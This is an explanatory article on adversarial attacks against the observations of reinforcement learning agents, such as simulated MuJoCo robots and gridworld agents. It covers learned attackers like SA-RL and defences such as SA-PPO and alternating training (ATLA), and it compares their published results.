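# Alternating training of reinforcement learning agents against learned observation attackers

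## What does it mean to attack an agent's observations?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward over time. Agents have learned to play video games and to make simulated robots run. They can also fail badly when the numbers that describe their surroundings are slightly wrong. A simulated robot that normally runs well, for example, may fall or walk the wrong way. One defence alternates between training the agent and training a second program, the attacker, to find the most damaging changes to these numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced this defence in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) and called it alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

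### Agents, rewards and PPO

At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. For a walking robot the state holds the positions and speeds of its joints. The agent picks an action $a_t$, here the torques at the joints. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For the robots discussed below, the policy is a small neural network that outputs the centre of a bell curve over actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

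$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Two related quantities recur in this literature. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Their difference, the advantage, measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice.

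Most of the studies train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round, PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates the advantage $A_t$ of every action taken, using a second network, the critic, that predicts $V$. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, by maximising the average of $\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,A_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one and $c$ is typically 0.2. Once $\rho_t$ passes the clipping limit in the direction that increases the objective, moving it further brings no more increase, so each round changes the policy only a little. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one. Because it learns only from data just collected with the current policy, an attack during data collection affects all the data used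 in the update.

### What the attacker may change

In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard formulation of the problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An SA-MDP is a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, B, R, p, \gamma)$ containing the states, actions, rewards, transitions and discount of an ordinary MDP, plus a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each state. An attacker $\nu$ picks an observation $\hat s = \nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, and the agent chooses its action from $\pi(a|\hat s)$. The environment still computes the reward and next state from the true $s$, which the attacker does not alter. The paper gives the example of a car that steers by GPS. A wrong reading does not change the car's location, but it can make the car turn as if it were on a different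 road and hit a wall.

In nearly all the experiments $B(s)$ contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ in each coordinate:

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \max_i |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far it can shift each coordinate of the observation at each step. There is no cap on the total over an episode, so the attacker may shift every reading by the full $\varepsilon$ at every step. The defender wants a policy whose return stays high under the worst permitted $\nu$, but a single policy that is best in every state does not always exist.

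Other work on "robust reinforcement learning" uses different attackers. An attack on actions alters the torques after the agent has chosen them. An attack on dynamics alters the environment itself, such as by changing the robot's mass or the ground's friction, or by pushing the robot. In RARL (2017), the best-known method of this type, a trained opponent applies forces to the robot, and the agent sees the results accurately. An observation attack falsifies what the agent sees and leaves the environment unchanged. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RobustRLlib* that protection against one kind of attack need not extend to the other. They tested 17 robust-learning algorithms on a benchmark of 273 disturbance settings and found that the disturbance a method claims to target does not reliably predict where it does well.

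### The test robots

The usual testbed is a set of simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robots earn reward mostly for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Ant has four. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

| Robot | Numbers in the observation | Budget ε | Natural reward, plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
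| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 |

Natural reward is the average reward per episode with no attack. The figures come from the 2021 study, in which Zhang and colleagues averaged over 50 episodes. Because reinforcement learning results vary widely between training runs, they trained 21 agents for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness. They also reported each agent's worst-attack reward, which is its lowest average reward against any of the attackers they tried.

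The budget applies to normalised observations, whose coordinates have comparable spreads. With the usual scaling to a standard deviation of one, a budget of 0.075 lets the attacker shift each reading by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation. Later work has mostly kept these budgets but changed the simulator. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the current "-v5" robots and notes that the older code depends on unmaintained "-v2" versions. Rewards are best compared within a study rather than between studies that use different versions.

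### Attacks that need no attacking policy

The simplest attack adds uniform random noise within the budget. It does little: the plain PPO Ant drops from 5,687 to 5,261.

Critic-based attacks, which Pattanaik and colleagues developed in 2018, start from the true state and use gradients to change the observation in several small steps. Each step moves in the direction that lowers $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$, the critic's estimate of how good the agent's resulting action is in the true state. The result depends heavily on the critic. PPO's critic estimates only $V$, so in 2020 Zhang and colleagues had to search for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat s)$ instead. This finds observations that resemble a bad situation, but they may not cause the agent to act badly in its actual situation. In the 2021 tests, a critic-based attack left the Ant with a reward of 4,934.

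The maximal action difference (MAD) attack does not need a critic. It searches $B(s)$ for the observation that moves the agent's distribution over actions furthest from its distribution on the true state. It ignores reward, relying on the fact that a large change in action usually does harm. Under this attack, the Ant agent's score falls to 1,759.

Robust Sarsa (RS) follows the gradient of a value function, as a critic-based attack does, but it learns that function itself. It runs the frozen agent and fits a new $Q^\pi$ to the agent's behaviour with a standard learning rule called Sarsa. An extra training term keeps $Q^\pi$ from jumping when the action changes slightly, since a jagged function gives useless gradients. Zhang and colleagues fitted 30 such functions per agent with different settings and kept the most damaging one. This attack lowers the Ant's score to 268, at which point the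 Ant has almost stopped moving.

Even RS can't plan a sequence of deceptions. It learns $Q^\pi$ from episodes without attacks, so it estimates the value of each bad action as if the agent's observations would be accurate from then on. An attacker that learns its own policy can plan such a sequence, and in the same tests it reduced the Ant's reward to −872 by making it walk away from its goal.

### Training on gradient-based attacks

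An obvious defence is to attack the agent during training and let it adapt. This method, called adversarial training, works for image classifiers, and several groups applied it to reinforcement learning. The early results were poor. On the Atari game Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, one attempt raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

The robots did worse. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents under a critic-based attack. Hopper's natural reward fell from 3,168 to 174 when half of the steps were attacked and to 6 when all of them were, and both Walker2d agents ended below zero. These agents had not learned to walk. The same attack barely affects a Walker2d agent that is already trained (4,589 against 4,620 without it), so an attack that does little harm to a trained policy can apparently still ruin training.

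When the group tried a critic-attack baseline again in 2021, the agents learned to walk, with natural rewards of 2,755 on Hopper and 3,469 on Ant. The contrast with the year before suggests that training settings matter a great deal here. But training on attacks made the Hopper agent less robust than plain PPO, which has no defence, and the Ant agent barely more robust. The worst-attack rewards were 291 on Hopper and −672 on Ant, compared with 636 and −872 for plain PPO.

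Hopper's scores under the separate attacks suggest why. The agent scored 2,681 under the critic-based attack, almost its natural reward, but only 291 under the learned attacker. It had learned to withstand little beyond the attack it trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of attacks built on a critic's gradient. Strengthening the attack is not a complete solution. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disturbances compound along an episode, so an overly aggressive attack can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while a weak one produces no useful robustness.

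### The smoothness penalty

The 2020 study proposed a different defence, which needs no attacked episodes. It starts from a bound. Let $\tilde V^\pi$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the worst attacker. Then

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big).$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If no permitted observation can change the agent's action distribution much, no attacker can reduce the agent's expected return much.

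Zhang and colleagues gave the constant as $\alpha = 2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$. Their proof omitted a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct the constant to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two differ by only one per cent, but both are very large. The corrected constant is 20,000 times the largest single reward, whereas no attack can reduce the discounted return by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the attacker can shift the action distribution by less than 0.01, which is probably much stricter than anything these agents achieve. It gives a good reason to prefer smooth policies but guarantees little about any particular policy.

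In practice the penalty replaces total variation with a related measure, the KL divergence, that is easier to compute. For PPO's bell-curve policies with centre $\mu(s)$ and fixed spread $\Sigma$ this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

summed over the states the agent visits. PPO with this term added to its loss, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$, is SA-PPO. The inner maximum is awkward, because its gradient is exactly zero at the starting point $\hat s = s$. One solver climbs with added random noise (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD). The other, convex relaxation, computes a guaranteed upper limit on how far the network's output can move. Andam and colleagues report that the original code implemented SGLD incorrectly and that later projects inherited the mistake. The SA-PPO figures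 below come from convex relaxation, so that error does not bear on them.

| Robot | Plain PPO | PPO trained on critic attacks | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 291 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 733 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 | 3,028 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 | 2,511 |

These are worst-attack rewards from the 2021 study, and SA-PPO is well ahead on every robot. It doesn't reduce natural reward on Walker2d, but it lowers HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 3,632. MAD maximises the quantity that the penalty holds down, so a good score against MAD is weak evidence that a smoothed agent is robust in general. Against the learned attacker, SA-PPO's Hopper keeps less than a third of its natural reward of 3,705. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also concludes that these early smoothness-based defences were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

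### Two kinds of weakness

A larger penalty does not close the gap. At the largest weight Zhang and colleagues tried on Hopper, natural reward fell to 1,436, and the agent still did worse than their own. They explain this by distinguishing two weaknesses. The neural network may respond wrongly to a small change in its input, much as an image classifier mislabels a slightly altered picture. Separately, the policy can be fragile even when perception is perfect.

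Their example of the second uses a lookup table instead of a neural network to choose actions, so there is no approximation error. An agent crosses a small grid towards a target worth +1, avoiding traps worth −1. Without interference, it reaches the target. An attacker that can only report one of the four neighbouring cells in place of the agent's true one can keep steering the agent into a trap indefinitely.

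The division is not entirely clean, since the bound above holds for a lookup table as well as for a network. Smoothing the policy until it acted the same in all neighbouring cells would make the agent immune to this attacker, but the agent could then not get round the traps, where neighbouring cells require different moves. It needs a policy that allows for false readings, and it has to learn that policy by training against an attacker strong enough to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues built ATLA's attacker, itself a reinforcement learner, for that purpose.

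## How can the worst attacker of a fixed agent be learned?

Reinforcement learning can train an attacker against a fixed agent because an agent that has stopped learning acts as part of an ordinary environment. The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat s$, and the agent's response to it helps determine the next state.

### The attacker's decision problem

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, merged the agent and the environment into a single MDP in which the attacker's action is the false observation. The following year Zhang and colleagues proved the same result for the SA-MDP. The new transition probabilities are

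$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\, p(s'|s,a).$$

The false observation enters only through the agent's choice of action, $\pi(a|\hat s)$.

The attacker's reward is minus the agent's. If $R(s,a,s')$ is the agent's expected reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the attacker's expected reward is

$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)}.$$

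The fraction is needed because the attacker's MDP doesn't record which action the agent took. It averages the agent's reward over the actions that could have led from $s$ to $s'$, weighting each by its probability given that transition. Averaging over $s'$ as well gives a simpler form, $-\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,r(s,a)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the agent's expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$. If the attacker reports a state outside the permitted set $B(s)$, it receives a constant reward so negative that doing so never benefits it.

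Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does best from every state at once. A worst attacker therefore always exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. The agent's value under this attacker, $\tilde V$, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The minimum selects the report that is worst for the agent, counting both immediate and later rewards. To solve the equation, one starts from any guess for $\tilde V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, at most about 0.5% of the initial error remains after fifty passes.

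All this requires the agent's policy to be stationary and memoryless, meaning that it doesn't change over time and depends only on the current observation. If the agent kept learning during the attack, $\pi(a|\hat s)$ would change, and so would the attacker's transition probabilities. An agent with memory may respond differently to the same $\hat s$ on two visits to the same state, so $s$ alone is no longer enough for the attacker to predict what comes next.

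In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) fix this by adding the stretch of history that the agent uses to the attacker's state. This can take a lot of computation, because the attacker's problem then grows with the size of the agent's policy written as a table over histories, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every extra step. In practice, Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a recurrent network whenever the agent has one.

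McMahan and colleagues also extend the reduction to attackers that can change the true state, the action or the reward. They split each time step into four sub-steps, one for each thing the attacker might change, and discount each by $\gamma^{1/4}$ so that a whole step still discounts by $\gamma$. For finite problems, the attacker can compute its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the original problem. But when the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately best policy for the defender is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

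### The gridworld attack

The attacker's problem can be solved exactly if the environment is small enough. For their 2021 gridworld, Zhang and colleagues computed the agent's lookup table with policy iteration, which is exact for small MDPs. A trap gives the agent a reward of −1 but, unlike the target, does not end the episode. The attacker can report any of the four neighbouring cells as the agent's position, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Both use a discount factor of 0.9.

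Suppose the agent stands just to the left of a trap. The action listed in its table for that cell is to move up, which takes it around the trap. For the cell above, where the path to the right is clear, the listed action is to move right. If the attacker falsely reports that the agent is in the upper cell, the agent moves right and enters the trap. The agent takes the worst available action even though every entry in its table is correct for its own cell.

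Solving the attacker's MDP produces a damaging report for every cell, and the agent hits a trap repeatedly without reaching the target. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward as minus infinity, although a controller with memory can recover nearly all of the reward in the same grid. The figure is infinite because it sums an endless series of penalties without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss could not exceed 10.

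An attacker can do this kind of damage with access to only part of the grid. McMahan and colleagues restricted theirs to two corner regions of a 10 × 10 grid. Their agent earned 1 for each step at its goal and lost 20 each time it entered a lava cell, and its best route earned 3 over 20 steps. False observations in one of the corners reduced this to −100, the penalty for entering lava five times. An agent that knew which regions were exposed could take a path between them and still earn 3.

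### What planning adds

A planning attacker judges each report by a different value function from the one RS uses. Russo and Proutiere show that if the agent's policy is deterministic, the attacker's value for reporting $\hat s$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^{\nu}(s,\hat s) = -\,Q^{\pi\circ\nu}\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big),$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the agent acting on the attacker's reports. The right-hand side measures how the agent will do if the attack continues, whereas the $Q^\pi$ of RS assumes that it stops after this step.

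A myopic attacker, which plans only one step at a time, can choose the opposite move from an attacker that plans ahead. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, construct small MDPs in which myopic attacks fail. In one of them, shown here with illustrative numbers, an agent goes to room A or room B and then makes one more choice there. Without interference, it can expect 9 in room A and 5.9 in room B. Its choice in room A is easy to corrupt, so under attack room A is worth only 4, while room B is still worth 5.4. A myopic attacker compares 9 with 5.9, steers the agent into room B and holds it to 5.4. A planning attacker steers it into room A and holds it to 4. Sun and colleagues prove that attacks of four common types, including MAD, RS and the critic-based attacks, can miss the optimum in this way.

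How much planning helps the attacker depends on the task. In Russo and Proutiere's 6 × 6 grid, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches either of two opposite corners, and the attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The planned attack keeps the agent from ever reaching either corner when it starts in 27 of the 34 possible cells. The critic-based attack does so for 26 cells, so planning adds almost nothing in this grid. A simpler attack, which only makes the agent's preferred action less likely, does so for 10.

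The gap is much larger on four standard control tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar, in two versions), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Here Russo and Proutiere trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and compared it with the critic-based attack, which they had found to be the most effective gradient method.

| Task | Reward lost to critic-based attack | Reward lost to learned attacker |
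|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| CartPole | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander | none | 17.9% |

On the last two tasks, someone who tested only with the critic-based attack would have concluded that the agents were safe.

### Learning the attacker with PPO

The MuJoCo robots have continuous observations, so a table of states is out of the question. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues instead represented the attacker as a neural network and trained it with PPO. Sun and colleagues later named this method SA-RL. It goes through these steps:

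1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a probability distribution over changes. The program samples a change $\Delta$ from it.
2. The program adds $\Delta$ to $s$ and clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, which gives $\hat s$.
3. The frozen agent reads $\hat s$ and picks an action $a$.
4. The environment applies $a$ to the true state and returns the agent's reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
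5. The program stores $(s, \Delta, -r, s')$ as one step of the attacker's experience.
6. When the batch is full, PPO updates the attacker's network, and collection starts again with the new version.

Clipping replaces the large negative constant in the theory because it keeps the attacker within the limit. The stored action is the unclipped $\Delta$, so for PPO the clipping is part of the environment, like the agent.

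SA-RL only has to run the agent, so it can attack a policy without access to its weights or gradients. It does need the true state, the agent's reward and a copy of the agent that stays fixed for a long time. Sun and colleagues trained each SA-RL attacker for 2 million steps on the three smaller robots and for 5 million on Ant.

One weakness of SA-RL is that the attacker has to choose a value for every number in the observation, which means 111 values per step for Ant and thousands for a video game image. Russo and Proutiere avoided this on Pong by describing each image with four numbers that give the positions of the ball and the two bats. Their attacker could move one object by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, it reduced the score of an agent with a perfect record to nearly the lowest possible. This approach requires someone to know which features matter. Sun and colleagues designed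 PA-AD to avoid the problem more generally by having the attacker choose a direction for the agent's action instead of a value for every number in the observation.

### Why "optimal" is in quotation marks

Solving the attacker's MDP exactly would give the lowest return the agent can receive within the budget. Training a network with PPO does not guarantee this, because the network may be unable to represent the best attacker, and training may settle on a mediocre one. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their trained attackers. The agent's worst-case reward is no higher than the reward measured under SA-RL, and it could be considerably lower.

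Their own results suggest that SA-RL does not always find the optimal attack. They attacked 28 agents, from seven training methods on four robots, and RS did more damage than SA-RL on five of them. An optimal attacker would always do at least as much damage as RS, except by chance in the sampled episodes. Some of the five gaps are small enough to be noise, but on one Walker2d agent RS cut the reward to 3,239 and SA-RL only to 3,663. Later, Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to cut the plain PPO Ant agent's reward to −2,580 within the same budget, compared with −872 for SA-RL.

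### Results against PPO and SA-PPO

SA-RL still clearly improved on earlier attacks. The table gives average episode rewards from the 2021 study for agents trained with plain PPO and with SA-PPO, the smoothness-penalty method.

| Robot | Training | No attack | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
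| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

SA-RL gives the lower reward in every row. On the plain PPO versions of HalfCheetah and Ant, RS more or less stops the robots, but in Zhang and colleagues' illustrations of the SA-RL attack, both robots move in the opposite direction from their goal, which is why their rewards are negative. Making them do this takes a long run of coordinated false readings.

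The difference is smaller on Hopper and Walker2d, where neither attack drives the reward below zero. This is likely because an episode in the standard versions of these two tasks ends when the robot falls. RS can already make the robot fall, and a planning attacker can do no more damage after that.

Smoothing prevented the reversals, so no SA-PPO agent has a negative score. Attackers could still gain by planning, since SA-RL lowered the scores of the Walker2d and Ant agents by about 900 points each more than RS did. Testing those agents only with RS would have overestimated their robustness.

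The comparison favours SA-RL in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent with different settings and reported the most damaging one, while RS had 30 attempts. The extra attempts alone could explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the 54 points on the SA-PPO Hopper. The reversals on HalfCheetah and Ant are too large for that to be a convincing explanation.

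Each of these attackers is a best response to one agent and can be less effective against others. In discrete MountainCar, Russo and Proutiere's attacker reduced the reward of the agent it had trained on by 49.9%, but the average reduction over three agents trained for the same task was 28.5%. On CartPole the two figures were almost equal, at 16.5% and 16.8%. An attacker may therefore need retraining when its agent changes, and how soon seems to vary by task.

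## How does alternating training work, and what did it gain on its own?

An agent that trains against one frozen attacker may learn to cope with that attacker and no other. ATLA avoids this by training the attacker alongside the agent. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi\circ\nu),$$

the policy whose return is highest when its own worst attacker chooses its observations. Solving the inner minimum properly would require a new SA-RL attacker after every change to the agent. ATLA instead improves each side a little in turn, starting from wherever the previous round left it.

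### One round of training

Zhang and colleagues start the agent and the attacker from untrained networks and repeat the following round:

1. The program freezes the attacker and runs the agent under attack. At each step the agent chooses its action $a_t$ from the false observation $\hat s_t$ that the attacker supplies.
2. The program stores $(\hat s_t, a_t, r_t, \hat s_{t+1})$ as the agent's experience.
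3. When the batch is full, PPO updates the agent. Steps 1 to 3 run $N_\pi$ times.
4. The program freezes the agent and trains the attacker on a batch of its own, exactly as in SA-RL. Step 4 runs $N_\nu$ times.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also use the same program to produce their test attacks, according to the notes published with their code. They load a finished agent and set its learning rate to zero, so that only the attacker learns.

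### Which observation the agent learns from

The agent's batch contains no true states. When PPO updates the agent, the probability ratio in its objective is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|\hat s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|\hat s_t)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for those that collected the batch. Both probabilities depend on the false observation, because that is what the agent was responding to.

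Suppose a Hopper is upright, receives a reading that it is leaning forward, throws its weight back and falls. PPO gives that action a negative advantage. With $\hat s_t$ in the ratio, the update makes the agent less likely to throw its weight back when it gets such a reading. If the ratio used $s_t$ instead, the update would discourage the action for an "upright" reading, which the agent did not receive, and its response to the leaning-forward reading would change only as far as the network generalised.

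Zhang and colleagues tried training the policy and the advantage estimates on true states. They report worse performance, but give no numbers, and attribute it to the departure from the SA-MDP. This explanation seems stronger for the policy than for the advantage estimates. When the agent and attacker are both fixed and neither has a memory, the true state determines the expected return. A critic that takes $s_t$ as input would therefore be valid in principle, and the agent doesn't need its critic after training. Because the paper describes the two changes together, the result doesn't settle which observation the critic should use.

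### Settings

The agent and the attacker each have their own policy and critic networks. In the memoryless version, each of these four networks has two hidden layers of 64 units.

Zhang and colleagues set $N_\pi = N_\nu = 1$ in every experiment and did not tune either number, so the attacker gets one batch of experience before the agent changes again. According to Chen and colleagues, the released settings use 2,441 rounds of 2,048 agent steps each, or about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for plain PPO. An SA-RL attacker that trains for 2 million steps against a frozen agent gets almost a thousand batches of that size. ATLA's attacker is probably never a full best response to the current agent. It can follow the agent because it keeps what it has learned from round to round and PPO's clipping keeps each change to the agent small.

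The learning rates also affect which side learns faster, and there is no agreed setting for the balance between the two. In the 2021 settings, the attacker's policy has just over three times the agent's learning rate on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but a quarter of it on Walker2d and a fifth on Ant. In the re-implementation by Chen and colleagues, the attacker's rate is 10 times the agent's on Hopper, 2.5 times on Walker2d and 30 times on HalfCheetah. The re-implementation keeps one attacker update per round on these robots but uses four on a car-racing game with image observations.

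Most of the agent's own settings in ATLA are the same as for plain PPO, but ATLA adds an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Zhang and colleagues added it because they found that learning under attack sometimes takes more exploration. Its weight was 0.01 on Hopper and 0.0003 on the other three robots.

The attacker has its full budget from the first round. This does little harm at first, because an untrained attacker does little more than add random noise, which these robots tolerate well. The attacker then improves only as the agent does. That may be why Zhang and colleagues reported that training reliably converged in all their environments, whereas earlier training under gradient-based attacks had produced robots that could not walk.

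In their re-implementation, Andam and colleagues raise the budget gradually from zero when collecting the agent's data, reaching the full value after 75% of training. They describe this schedule as important for convergence. Their attacker always trains at the full budget. They also offer a second way to enforce the limit, in which the attacker's network ends in a function with outputs between −1 and 1. The program multiplies these outputs by the budget, so they don't need clipping.

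Alternating training can also work without PPO, or even without a simulator. Chen and colleagues adapted it to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. Their attacker cannot test its false observations in an environment, so it uses gradients to learn to lower the critic's value estimate for the action the agent would choose. This makes the attacker closer to the older critic-based attacks than to SA-RL.

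### Opponents that push the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, an earlier method with the same two-phase loop as ATLA. RARL updates the agent for some iterations with a learned opponent frozen, then updates the opponent with the agent frozen. As in ATLA, the opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's. But RARL's opponent pushes the robot rather than altering its observations. It pushes the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah.

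Pinto and colleagues wanted robots that would still work when the real world differed from the simulator. They reasoned that an error in the simulated physics acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, is like a force at the foot that opposes its motion. They trained 50 agents per task with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and their agents performed better than plain TRPO agents when the torso's mass or the ground's friction changed.

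The agent's problem is very different in the two methods, as one can see by freezing the opponent. In RARL, both players see the true state $s$. If the frozen opponent chooses force $b$ with probability $\nu(b|s)$, the agent faces the transition probabilities

$$p_\nu(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \nu(b|s)\,p(s'|s,a,b).$$

This is an ordinary MDP with slightly unusual transition dynamics. The agent still knows its exact state, and a memoryless policy can be optimal.

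In ATLA, the physics stay the same but the agent receives $\hat s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s|s)$. Zhang and colleagues show that this makes the agent's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations give only incomplete information about the state. In the gridworld, an agent that observes one cell may actually be in any neighbouring cell, and the right move may be different in each. The best policy may then need to remember earlier observations, and even good solvers can find it only for small problems. A memoryless agent has to respond to each observation in the same way, whatever the true state.

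This may explain why the two methods had different effects on natural reward. The best RARL agents did better than the best plain TRPO agents on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), and about equally well on Hopper. Memoryless ATLA lowered natural reward on all four robots. The studies used different algorithms and selected their agents differently, so only the direction of the change can be compared, not its size. A robot can become steadier by learning to withstand pushes without giving up any information, but if it learns to rely less on its sensors, it has to act less precisely even when the readings are accurate.

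Alternating training can still be difficult with full observation. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later work in which RARL could be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current one and the costs are quadratic.

### How the 2021 agents were chosen and attacked

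Zhang and colleagues attacked all the agents in each set of 21 with random noise, the critic-based attack, MAD and RS, and ranked them by their lowest reward under any of the four. They then used their strongest attack, training SA-RL attackers against only the median agent in each set.

In the notes with the code, Zhang and colleagues describe the ranking slightly differently, as one under six attacks. The paper's version seems more likely, because including SA-RL would have meant training at least 100 attackers per agent, or at least 2,100 for each method on each robot. If the paper's version is right, the chosen agent is the median under the weaker attacks and may not be the median under SA-RL. In the notes, Zhang and colleagues also advise others to train at least ten agents and report the median.

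The remaining attack, Snooping, comes from earlier work by Inkawhich and colleagues. The attacker observes the agent for 100 episodes and trains a second network to imitate it. The attacker then runs MAD on the imitation and shows the resulting false observation to the real agent. Snooping requires no access to the agent's weights, and it was never the most damaging attack on any agent in the study.

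Two features of the design limit what can be concluded from the results. The standard deviations are taken over 50 episodes of one agent, so they measure variation between episodes but not between training runs. Each agent also faced a large set of SA-RL attackers, but the set differed between methods. For ATLA agents, the search covered learning rates from 0.3 to 3 times those of the attacker used in training. For the others, it covered 0.3 to 3 times the agent's own learning rates.

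### Results for memoryless agents

Zhang and colleagues also trained recurrent agents, which did better, but the memoryless agents show most directly what alternation adds to plain PPO. The worst-attack columns for SA-PPO and ATLA include the standard deviation over episodes.

| Robot | Natural, SA-PPO | Natural, ATLA | Worst attack, plain PPO | Worst attack, SA-PPO | Worst attack, ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
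| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,559 | 636 | 1,076 ± 791 | 976 ± 40 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,138 | 1,086 | 2,908 ± 1,136 | 2,213 ± 915 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 5,417 | −660 | 3,028 ± 23 | 2,170 ± 2,097 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,894 | −872 | 2,511 ± 1,117 | 33 ± 327 |

Alternating training with ATLA gives a higher worst-attack reward than plain PPO on every robot, by 340 points on Hopper and by 2,830 on HalfCheetah. It also gives a higher worst-attack reward on every robot than training on critic-based attacks, which supports the explanation that those attacks were too weak. However, ATLA's natural reward is between 14% and 30% lower than plain PPO's.

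The comparison with SA-PPO is less favourable. In the paper's tables, SA-PPO has a higher worst-attack reward than memoryless ATLA on all four robots. Yet the paper's text states that memoryless ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d and is competitive on HalfCheetah. The claim about Hopper and Walker2d is true of the recurrent ATLA agents, so applying it to the memoryless ones may be a mistake.

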